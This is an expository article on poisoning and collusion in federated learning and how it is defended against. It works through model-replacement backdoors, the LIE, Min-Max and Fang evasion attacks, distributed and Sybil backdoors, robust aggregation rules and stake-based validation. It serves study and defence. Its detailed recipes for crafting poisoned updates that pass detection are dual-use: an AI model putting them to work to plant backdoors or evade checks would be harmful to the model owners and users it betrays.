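# Defending federated learning against poisoning and collusion: validator scoring, reputation, weighted voting and stakes

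## How federated learning works and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method's name and standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because the photos and typed messages on a phone are good training data but often too private to upload. According to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting credit risk.

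Because the data stays private, nobody but its owner can check directly whether an update came from honest training. A malicious participant can corrupt its data or its update. This is called poisoning, and its aim is either to make the model worse or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Defences either inspect the updates or give participants a reason to behave honestly, and both kinds have to fit into normal training.

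### One training round

Most papers call the participants "clients" and the central party "the server". Some systems have no server, so the more general terms are *worker*, for a participant that trains the model on its own data, and *aggregator*, for whatever combines the workers' results.

In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, called federated averaging, training proceeds in rounds. The aggregator picks a random fraction of the workers and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each chosen worker $k$ then runs stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each lower the model's error on a handful of examples, for a fixed number of passes over its $n_k$ local examples. It ends up with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends that back. The aggregator takes an average in which workers with more data count for more:

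$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k,$$

where both sums run over the workers in that round. Defences usually work with the *update*, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ between what the worker received and what it returned. Because the weights add up to one, the same average is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

Take a model with just two parameters, currently at (1.0, 2.0), and three workers:

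| Worker | Examples | Weight | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | (+0.4, −0.2) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (+0.2, +0.1) |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | (−0.1, +0.3) |

The first parameter moves by 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the second by −0.02 + 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.19. The next shared model is (1.04, 2.19).

Now suppose A is malicious and sends −10 instead of +0.4. The first parameter moves by −1.0 and lands on zero, although A holds only a tenth of the data and the other two workers are honest. Plain averaging doesn't limit this, so A can shift the result by any amount if it sends ten times that amount. A can also inflate its weight if the aggregator doesn't check how many examples each worker reports. If A claims 9,100 examples, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91.

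### When honest workers disagree

An update like −10 among values below one is easy to spot. Subtler poison would also be fairly easy to spot if all honest updates looked alike, as they do when the data is IID (independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues define this as the case where each worker holds a random sample of the training examples, so that the error on its own data equals, on average, the error over everybody's data. When the data is non-IID, a worker's local error can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall error. Most real deployments are non-IID, since a phone holds what one person types and a hospital holds the records of its own patients.

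Suppose two hospitals train a model to tell tuberculosis from lung cancer on chest scans, and the model currently gives each disease a probability of 0.5 on every scan. Tuberculosis accounts for 90% of the cases at the first hospital, and lung cancer accounts for 90% at the second. The model's parameters include two biases, one per disease, which raise or lower the score for that disease regardless of the scan. With the usual loss function (cross-entropy), a gradient step moves each bias in proportion to the disease's share of the local cases minus the probability the model gave it. For a step size of one, the first hospital's update to the (tuberculosis, cancer) biases is (+0.4, −0.4) and the second's is (−0.4, +0.4).

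These two updates are exact opposites, and both hospitals computed them correctly. If the hospitals are the same size, the updates average to zero, which is right for a combined population split half and half. But if eight more hospitals like the first join, the second becomes the only one of ten whose update points the other way. An aggregator that has only the ten updates cannot tell that hospital from an attacker, even though the hospital has half of all the cancer cases if all ten are the same size.

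Researchers seldom have data from real hospitals to experiment on, so they cut up a public dataset to imitate such differences. The common recipe comes from Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, who extended an earlier use of it. For each worker they draw a random list of class proportions $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of proportions that sum to one, and then hand the worker examples in those proportions:

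$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p).$$

Here $p$ is the class mix of the whole population, and the concentration $\alpha$ controls how closely each worker's mix follows it. The workers' data becomes more skewed as $\alpha$ shrinks, from every worker having the same mix as $\alpha$ goes to infinity to each worker holding a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

Hsu and colleagues divided the training images of CIFAR-10, small colour pictures in ten classes, among 100 workers and ran federated averaging with no attacker. In the most skewed splits, accuracy was 30.1%, against 86.0% for ordinary training with all the data in one place. Letting the aggregator carry over momentum from earlier rounds raised accuracy in those splits to 76.9%. Skew alone can therefore reduce accuracy as much as a serious attack, so a low accuracy figure for a defended model means little without the figure for the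 same data split with no attack and no defence.

An alpha of 0.5 is a common default. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, uses it, as do *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026). But results from two papers that both report "alpha = 0.5" may not be comparable, because papers define alpha differently. Hsu and colleagues divide alpha among the classes, so that with ten equally common classes each gets $\alpha/10$, whereas *Rethinking LoRA* gives every class the full alpha. With ten classes and an alpha of 0.5, two examples drawn at random from one worker's data share a label about 70% of the time under the definition of Hsu and colleagues and about 25% of the time under that of *Rethinking LoRA*, compared with 10% for IID data.

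Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that around half tested on IID data, where, they note, defending is easier.

### What the attacker can do

How far a defence can be trusted depends on its threat model, the assumptions about the attacker under which it was tested. Papers differ most on the share of workers they assume are malicious. Khan and colleagues use 20%, which they describe as a common benchmark. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such shares are unrealistic for a large commercial service. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of them would control 250 million phones. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of workers when the attacker can only tamper with training data, and at 0.01% when it must break into devices and rewrite their updates. They conclude from their experiments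 that even plain averaging is "highly robust" at these levels, but this is a generous reading of some of their results. With 0.01% of workers sending rewritten updates, accuracy on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, fell from 83.4% to 73.4%.

What an attacker knows matters as much as how many workers it controls. Someone who feeds bad data into an app may never see the model, while an attacker inside a worker's software sees the parameters every time the aggregator selects that worker. Researchers usually assume the attacker also knows the rule the aggregator uses to combine updates. The strongest assumption is that the attacker can read the honest workers' updates before sending its own. This allows an *informed attack*, in which the attacker builds a poisoned update to look normal beside the honest ones. Without that access, the attacker can still estimate what honest updates look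 like by training properly on the clean data of the workers it controls.

Several malicious workers may also coordinate. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume they can exchange data and updates, and *FIDELIS* (2025), a blockchain-based defence, assumes that attackers may collaborate and sit out some rounds. Often one person controls all of these workers. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes this kind of attack, called a Sybil attack, as one in which a malicious participant creates many fake identities to gain disproportionate influence.

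How feasible that is depends on who may join. In a closed consortium of, say, twenty banks, every member has signed a contract, runs professionally maintained software and takes part in every round. One rogue bank is 5% of the workers and cannot increase its share. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider poisoning unlikely there. A phone service is much bigger but still has a gatekeeper, and the low percentages in their paper rest on the explicit assumption that it keeps fake accounts out. A system that anyone may join has no gatekeeper. If 100 honest workers take part and an attacker registers 100 identities, half the workers are malicious, and the only obstacle is the price of an identity. Designers of open systems therefore need to plan for the high malicious shares that look absurd for Gboard.

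The aggregator is another possible point of attack. McMahan and colleagues concede that the workers have to place some trust in it, and most defences assume that it is honest. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) places the usual attacker among the workers but notes that one could also sit at the server or on the channel between them. According to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, a compromised server can change the workers' weights, send different models to different workers, or help a malicious worker plant a backdoor. Since the server also holds most of the evidence, the workers may find it hard to prove an attack afterwards.

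### Doing without a central server

One response is to replace the server with a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that is copied across many computers. Each block of entries contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous block, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The computers follow a fixed procedure to agree on which block to add next. A *smart contract* is a program stored on the ledger that runs automatically when its conditions are met. In federated learning, workers can post their updates to the ledger, and a smart contract can average them using rules that everyone can read.

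The ledger shows who submitted what and ensures that the contract treated it according to the rules, but it does not ensure that the updates are good. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out this limitation of earlier blockchain designs in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, and add voting and deposits. In each round, randomly chosen workers submit updates, and other participants, called *validators*, test the combined result on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. Workers and validators both put up a *stake*, a deposit that they get back if all goes well. After a violation, the contract can confiscate some or all of the stake, which is called *slashing*.

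Validators can cheat too, and Dong and colleagues count dishonest voting as a separate attack. A lazy validator might also copy the votes that others have posted on the public ledger. *Commit and reveal* prevents copying by having each validator first publish a hash of its vote (a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original) and disclose the vote only once all the hashes are in. Each validator must add a secret random number to its vote before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash "accept" and "reject" and see which one matches.

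### Measuring a defence

*Accuracy* is the share of test examples that the finished model classifies correctly. It shows whether an attempt to ruin the model worked, but it is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor, since a well-made one leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. For backdoors, researchers report the *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs carrying the attacker's trigger for which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Overall accuracy can also hide harm to individual workers. A defence that excludes the cancer hospital may barely lower average accuracy while making the model useless there, yet Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the papers they surveyed evaluated performance worker by worker.

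Where a defence accepts or rejects individual updates, three further measures describe its decisions. The *true positive rate* is the share of malicious updates that it rejects, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest updates that it rejects. *Precision* is the share of rejected updates that really were malicious. The two rates on their own do not determine precision, because it also depends on how common attackers are. If $m$ is the malicious share of all updates, then

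$$\text{precision} = \frac{m \cdot \text{TPR}}{m \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-m)\cdot \text{FPR}} .$$

Consider a defence that catches 90% of malicious updates and wrongly rejects 10% of honest ones, over 10,000 updates:

| Malicious share | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 | 69% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 32% |
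| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 999 of 9,990 | 0.9% |

The defence is the same in every row. It looks respectable at a malicious share of 20%, which is commonly used in experiments, but at 1%, eleven of every twelve rejected updates are honest. If rejection only means that an update sits out one round, a large system can probably tolerate these mistakes, provided they do not keep falling on the same unusual workers. If rejection costs a worker its deposit, honest participants pay most of the fines. For half of the rejected updates to be malicious at a 1% share, with nine in ten attackers still caught, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

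## How malicious and colluding workers corrupt the model

Because plain averaging does not limit any single update, an attacker can set the result to whatever it likes. Suppose ten workers have equal weight and nine honest ones send +1 for some parameter, while the tenth wants the average to be −5. The ten values must then add up to −50, so the attacker sends −59:

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + (-59)}{10} = -5 .$$

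The attacker can do this for every parameter at once and so choose the entire next model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used this to plant a backdoor, in an attack they call model replacement. The attacker trains its own model $X$, which does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. If it sent the ordinary update $X - w_t$, averaging would cancel most of it and the shared model would soon forget the backdoor. So the attacker multiplies the update by the number of workers $n$. With equal weights, the next model is

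$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(n(X - w_t) + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k\Big) = X + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k .$$

In the example above, the attacker would send −50 and get an average of −4.1, because the honest workers still contribute +0.9. The attack works best near the end of training, when honest updates are small. If the aggregator applies only a fraction $\eta$ of the average, the factor becomes $n/\eta$. Workers usually don't know $n$ or $\eta$, but an attacker can estimate the factor from experiments, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a smaller factor still gives good backdoor accuracy. The attack takes a single round. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that it succeeded on more than 90% of backdoor inputs in a model for next-word prediction.

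An update many times longer than the others is easy to spot. To make $X$ itself less conspicuous, the attacker can train it on a combined loss, $\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{ano}}$, where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on ordinary and backdoored examples and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model looks. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that several workers can also share the scaling. Among 100 workers, a single attacker has to scale its update by 100, but ten attackers each need to scale theirs by only 10. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than a slower method, in which several workers submit backdoored updates over many rounds.

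### Attacks that ignore the other workers

A blind attack uses only what the malicious worker already has, which makes it cheap and, in most cases, conspicuous.

*Label flipping* is the simplest attack. The worker trains normally, but on wrong labels. With $L$ classes numbered from zero, a common rule changes label $l$ to $L - 1 - l$, so in a set of handwritten digits every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 becomes an 8. An attacker with a narrower aim might relabel only the 1s as 7s. Neither version requires access to the training software, but the attacker can only send updates that some dataset would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is 0 or 1, whatever the data. They also found that more mislabelled examples give longer and more harmful updates, so capping the number of examples each worker may use is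 an effective defence.

In the *Gaussian noise* attack, a worker corrupts its update with random numbers. Zhang and colleagues define the attack as replacing the whole update with draws from a normal distribution of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. In *PoCQ*, a defence for federated learning without a server, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) add the noise to a properly trained update, which therefore still contains honest work. Results for "Gaussian noise" in different papers may therefore not be for the same attack.

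*Sign flipping* reverses the update:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = -\lambda \Delta .$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the update keeps its length but reverses direction. If 4 of 20 workers do this and all the updates would otherwise be the same, the average is (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6 of the honest step. Training slows down but still moves in the right direction. To reverse the average, the four attackers need a $\lambda$ above 4, which makes their updates more than four times as long as everyone else's.

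### Attacks built to look normal

Informed attacks exploit the differences between honest updates. A defence has to tolerate those differences, so the attacker keeps malicious updates within the tolerated range.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, introduced the best-known of these attacks, usually shortened to LIE. For each parameter $j$, the attacker takes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest updates and has all its workers send

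$$\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j ,$$

or the same with a plus sign. If the data is IID, honest training on its own workers' data is enough to estimate both numbers.

The choice of $z$ rests on an argument about majorities. Many defences trust values near the median. If enough honest workers happen to lie further out than the malicious value, that value becomes the median. With $n$ workers of whom $m$ are malicious, the formula in Zhang and colleagues is

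$$z_{\max} = \max\left\{ z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - m} \right\},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

With 50 workers, 12 of them malicious, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs 14 honest workers with values beyond its own. That leaves 24 of the 38 honest workers closer to the mean, and 24/38 is 0.632, for which a normal table gives $z \approx 0.34$. The first version of the paper by Baruch and colleagues has a slightly different formula, which divides by all 50 workers and gives 36/50 = 0.72 and $z \approx 0.58$. That value is too large, because only about 11 of the 38 honest workers would be beyond 0.58 standard deviations, and together with the 12 attackers they make 23, not 26.

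Even a shift of 0.34 standard deviations can reverse the direction of training. Suppose honest workers' values for one parameter have a mean of +0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.40. Malicious workers submit 0.10 − 0.34 × 0.40, or about −0.04. An aggregator that takes the median then moves the parameter the wrong way. The plain average only drops from 0.10 to about 0.07, because the 38 honest workers dilute the 12 malicious ones. The published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* states that the attack needs high enough variance between the workers' gradients.

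Baruch and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, and let 20% of the workers shift every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% of its original value under plain averaging, which has no defence. It fell by 45% under trimmed mean, which discards extreme values parameter by parameter, by 66% under Krum, which keeps only the single update closest to its neighbours, and by 52% under Bulyan, which combines the two. All three defences therefore did worse than no defence. These figures do not measure the damage from an attacker that keeps to the formula, because a full standard deviation is more than three times the shift the formula allows when 20% of workers are malicious.

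LIE can also plant a backdoor. The attacker trains on images with a bright square in one corner and keeps each parameter within a small distance of the honest mean. With 24% of workers malicious and that distance limited to 0.2 standard deviations, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of marked CIFAR-10 images under the three defences, but on 7% under plain averaging. Plain averaging isn't generally safer, though. When Baruch and colleagues loosened the limit in a test on handwritten digits, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging too.

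*Min-Max* replaces the argument about medians with one about distances. The attacker starts from the honest mean $\mu$ and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction $p$, for instance straight against the mean, without ending up further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \mu + \gamma p, \qquad \max_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert .$$

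It then searches for the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies this. Suppose the honest updates are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both raise the first parameter by 1, but they move the second in opposite directions. Their mean is (1, 0) and the distance between them is 2. If the attacker moves back from the mean along the first parameter, it can go as far as $\gamma = \sqrt{3}$, which gives (−0.73, 0). This update is exactly 2 away from each honest one, so a distance check has no basis for rejecting it, yet it lowers the parameter that both honest updates raise. The attacker can move this far because the honest updates differ on the second parameter, and non-IID data makes honest updates differ more.

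The attack that Fang and colleagues published in 2020 targets a particular aggregation rule, so an attacker that does not know the rule has to assume one. The attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, records these directions as a list $s$ of +1s and −1s, and sends $-\lambda s$. It looks for a large $\lambda$ at which the rule still accepts the update. If the rule is Krum, the attacker can run Krum on its own machine, using the crafted update and the updates its workers would have sent if honest, and adjust $\lambda$ until Krum picks the crafted one. If no value works, it adds more crafted updates, so that they are one another's close neighbours.

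Shejwalkar and colleagues also tailor the harmful direction to the data. Their attacker runs training in reverse, raising the model's error on good examples with each step, then rescales the resulting update to do the most damage the aggregation rule lets through.

### What coordination adds

When malicious workers add noise independently, it partly cancels out. If $m$ of $n$ workers each add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}\,\sigma/n$. If they instead all shift their updates in the same direction by an amount $\delta$, the average moves by $m\delta/n$. With 12 attackers among 50 workers, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.07$\sigma$, while the shared shift moves the average by 0.24$\delta$.

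Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ, in which small committees compare each update with the few others they hold, by raising the number of attackers in a network of 20 from 4 to 11. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 73.1%, even with attackers in the majority, because their updates did not resemble one another. Under sign flipping, accuracy was still 77.6% with 8 attackers but fell to 13.2% with 10. By then, reversed updates had become the norm in the committees, and PoCQ excluded 96% of the honest updates.

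Workers who coordinate can also divide a backdoor among themselves. In the *distributed backdoor attack*, the attacker splits the trigger into pieces, and each malicious worker trains on images that contain only its piece. If the trigger is a pattern of four bars, four workers get one bar each. After training, the attacker shows the model all four bars together. No single update contains the full backdoor, so each is harder to detect. The survey by Liang and colleagues still reports a higher success rate for this method than for a single worker with the whole trigger.

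Planting a backdoor through several workers also helps it last. Later rounds of honest training may gradually erase a backdoor planted by only one worker, according to *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*. Zhang and colleagues describe two other ways to make a backdoor last. In Neurotoxin, the attacker changes only parameters that honest updates rarely touch, so honest workers do not overwrite its changes. Edge-case backdoors use rare inputs, such as unusual historical handwriting, instead of an artificial trigger.

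In a Sybil attack, one person gains the advantages of collusion by controlling many identities. Each extra identity lets the others send less conspicuous updates. Against 100 honest workers with equal weight, a single identity has to scale its update by 101 to replace the model. Ten identities each need a factor of 11, and a hundred each need a factor of 2. The attacker can also get around defences that assume an honest majority by outnumbering the honest workers. In systems with voting or reputation, the identities can vote for each other, or take turns attacking so that none of them builds up a bad record.

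### Free-riding

A free-rider wants the finished model, or payment for helping to train it, without doing the work. It might send random numbers, resend its own update from an earlier round or copy another worker's. It isn't trying to harm the model and would usually prefer a good one.

Free-riding can therefore do almost no damage to accuracy. If 4 workers out of 20 send updates of zero, the average moves 80% as far as it should, so training takes longer but produces much the same model. Liang and colleagues report that free-riding has little effect on how useful the model is but slows training down severely. But if four free-riders all copy the same worker, that worker's update counts five times and makes up a quarter of the average. This hardly matters with IID data, but with non-IID data it pulls the model towards the peculiarities of that worker's data. Zhang and colleagues list this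 as an attack called *mimic*, and it would be hard for an aggregator to filter out because the copied update is genuine.

A defence that looks only for harmful updates will miss most free-riders. Published hashes can expose those who copy another worker's update exactly. PoCQ applies commit and reveal to the updates themselves, so identical updates show up as identical hashes. But a tiny change to an update produces a completely different hash, and Abed and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not catch a copy with small changes that preserve its length.

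### How much damage attackers do

Shejwalkar and colleagues make the best-known argument that poisoning is a minor problem. They put the share of workers that an attacker could fully control at no more than 0.01%, partly because of the cost. They estimate that buying and modifying each phone costs about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost about $2.5 million, before paying anyone to keep the scheme hidden and up to date. Someone with that much control over other people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker might control more than 10% of workers, but would probably control the server as well, and most defences do not cover that case.

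Shejwalkar and colleagues' evidence that plain averaging survives a very small share of malicious workers is weaker than it looks. In their FEMNIST experiment, the aggregator picked 50 of 34,000 workers in each of 500 rounds. At a malicious share of 0.01%, only three or four workers are malicious, and the aggregator picks one of them two or three times in the whole run. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that one such pick is enough to stop the model from learning further. But they score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that trains well for 300 rounds and then collapses can still count as robust. They also mention that real systems may use up to 5,000 workers per round. With that many, the aggregator would pick a malicious worker about every other round. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper reports a ten-point drop in FEMNIST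 accuracy in its introduction but a drop of about two points in a later section.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' results for simple defences are more convincing. When the aggregator only limited the length of each update, the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in most settings, even with 1% of workers malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, it lost less than five points. This is good evidence that a large service with a gatekeeper can handle attempts to ruin its model. The evidence does not cover backdoors, which the experiments left out. In an appendix, they note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although it fails to lower general accuracy even with no defence.

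Abed and colleagues provide recent figures for smaller networks with a larger malicious share. They trained on PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes, with 4 of 20 workers malicious, and let the informed attackers see all the honest updates. The accuracy columns below are for plain averaging, and the last column is for PoCQ.

| Attack | Accuracy, non-IID | Accuracy, IID | Malicious updates PoCQ rejected, non-IID |
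|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 78.8% | – |
| Gaussian noise | 74.7% | 78.3% | 93% |
| Sign flipping | 67.9% | 75.7% | 91% |
| LIE | 77.0% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Min-Max | 75.6% | 75.5% | 5% |
| Fang | 76.8% | 78.4% | 7.5% |

PoCQ almost never caught some of the attacks, but those did little harm, and the most harmful attack was easy to catch. LIE updates were closer to the typical direction than honest updates were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 against 0.23 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). A LIE update is the honest average with a small shift, while each honest update also reflects the quirks of one worker's data.

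These results seem to contradict the large losses that Baruch and colleagues found, probably because their attack was stronger. For 4 attackers among 20 workers, the LIE formula gives a $z$ of about 0.16, which moves the plain average by 0.03 standard deviations, whereas Baruch and colleagues moved it by 0.2. Both teams used small image classifiers (the one for PathMNIST had about 1.7 million parameters), so their figures are a poor guide to how the same attacks would affect the fine-tuning of a large language model.

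### Why weak attacks make poor tests

Label flipping, Gaussian noise and sign flipping are popular in experiments because they are easy to implement. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, noise and sign flipping were among the most damaging attacks on CIFAR-10, while LIE was among the most damaging on handwritten digits. But noise and sign flipping are easy to detect, because strong noise makes an update unusually long and sign flipping reverses its direction. A defence that checks length and direction, as PoCQ does, will stop both.

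Krum and trimmed mean were designed to remove values far from the rest, and they looked strong in tests with such values. An attacker who knows about these defenses would send different values. The LIE attack did more damage with the defenses in place than without them.

A defence's detection rate can vary widely with the strength of the attack, even for a single type of blind attack. When Abed and colleagues varied the amount of Gaussian noise under non-IID data, PoCQ rejected 13% of malicious updates at a noise level of 0.002 and 93% at 0.004. Testing only one of these levels could make the defence look either useless or excellent. Yet accuracy was about the same, at 76.3% and 76.8%, because the weaker noise did little harm. A detection rate is therefore informative only when reported with the damage that missed updates cause, and only if the experimenters have also tried an attack tuned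 to evade that defence.

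## Comparing updates with one another

An aggregator with no data of its own can still compare the updates it receives. Most defences that do this assume that honest updates resemble one another and malicious ones stand out. Many papers call these defences *Byzantine-robust*, after a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

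The *coordinate-wise median* treats each parameter separately. The aggregator sorts the values that the workers sent for that parameter and keeps the middle one. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* drops a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. With $n$ workers, and $U_k$ the set of values left for parameter $k$, the result is

$$u_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x .$$

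*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as simple and fast, but less than optimal for models with many parameters.

Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, compares whole updates. They first considered picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two attackers can defeat that rule. Suppose four honest workers send 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3 for some parameter, one attacker sends −28.9 and an accomplice sends −5. The average of all six values is −5, and the average of a set of values has the smallest sum of squared distances to them, so the rule picks −5.

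Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. If $f$ is the number of malicious workers the rule should tolerate, each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result, and the aggregator discards all the others.

Here are five workers and one parameter, with E malicious and $f = 1$, so that each score covers the two nearest values:

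| Worker | Update | Two nearest values | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9, 1.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.2, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.3, 0.9 | 0.10 |
| D | 1.3 | 1.2, 0.9 | 0.17 |
| E | −10 | 0.5, 0.9 | 229.06 |

The −10 pulls the plain average down to −1.22, although the honest workers average 0.98. The median is 0.9. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, −10 and 1.3, and averages the rest to get 0.87. Krum selects a single update, C's 1.2.

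All three rules stop the outlier, but Krum discards four of the five updates. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, and practitioners often prefer it. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Their error bounds for it are never worse than those for Krum, and are better under conditions they consider realistic.

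### Why honest workers must be the majority

Suppose A and B also send −10. The median becomes −10. Krum also picks −10, because each of the three identical updates has two neighbours at distance zero. The trimmed mean still drops only one value at each end and gives −6.3. A cleverer rule would not help, because three honest workers and two attackers could produce the same five numbers. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) notes that no guarantee is possible once half the workers are malicious. According to *FedUP* (2025), methods that try to identify the malicious workers have the same limit.

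The exact limits differ a little. Krum needs $2f + 2 < n$, so with $n = 20$ workers it tolerates $f = 8$ attackers, while a modified version in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) tolerates 9. The trimmed mean must drop at least one value from each end per attacker. If only A joins E in sending −10, trimming one value from each end leaves one −10 in the average and gives −2.6. Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider the need to set such numbers the main weakness of these defences, because nobody knows the number of attackers in advance. Setting $f$ too high is safer against attackers but discards more honest updates.

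### When rare data looks like an attack

The proof for Krum assumes that all honest updates come from the same distribution. The ten hospitals from the first section don't meet this assumption, because nine send (+0.4, −0.4) for the tuberculosis and cancer biases while the cancer hospital sends (−0.4, +0.4). The plain average is (+0.32, −0.32), so the cancer hospital has a small effect. The median is (+0.4, −0.4), the same as it would be without the cancer hospital. Krum gives the same result, as does a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values for each bias.

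Aggregation rules can erase the updates of large groups too. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which ten workers hold +1 and eleven hold −1. The true average is about −0.05, but the median, Krum and the *geometric median* (the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the updates) all return −1.

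They then trained a digit classifier with 20 workers and no attackers, on data where each digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Rare digits barely affect total accuracy, so Krum and the median did worse than these figures suggest. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, accuracy below 90% here corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches of training examples would fix a similar problem in IID data, where honest updates differ only by chance, but they would not fix this one.

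An attacker can cause the same failure deliberately by copying one honest worker, as in the mimic attack. When 5 of 25 workers did this on non-IID data in which every digit was equally common, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3% and the median's to 64.3%, while plain averaging stayed at 92.7%. On IID data, all three stayed above 90%.

### The error that no rule can remove

A better rule would not solve this problem completely. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training algorithm there are honest workers and attackers for which

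$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat{x}) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \Omega(\delta \zeta^2).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the model that training produces, and $f$ is the error averaged over the honest workers. Its gradient $\nabla f$ is zero at the best model, so a large gradient means that training did not reach that model. The malicious share of the workers is $\delta$. At any model, the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean is at most $\zeta^2$, which limits how much honest workers disagree. $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times", and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the algorithm. The error also exceeds its minimum by $\Omega(\delta\zeta^2/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the least curvature of the honest workers' error functions.

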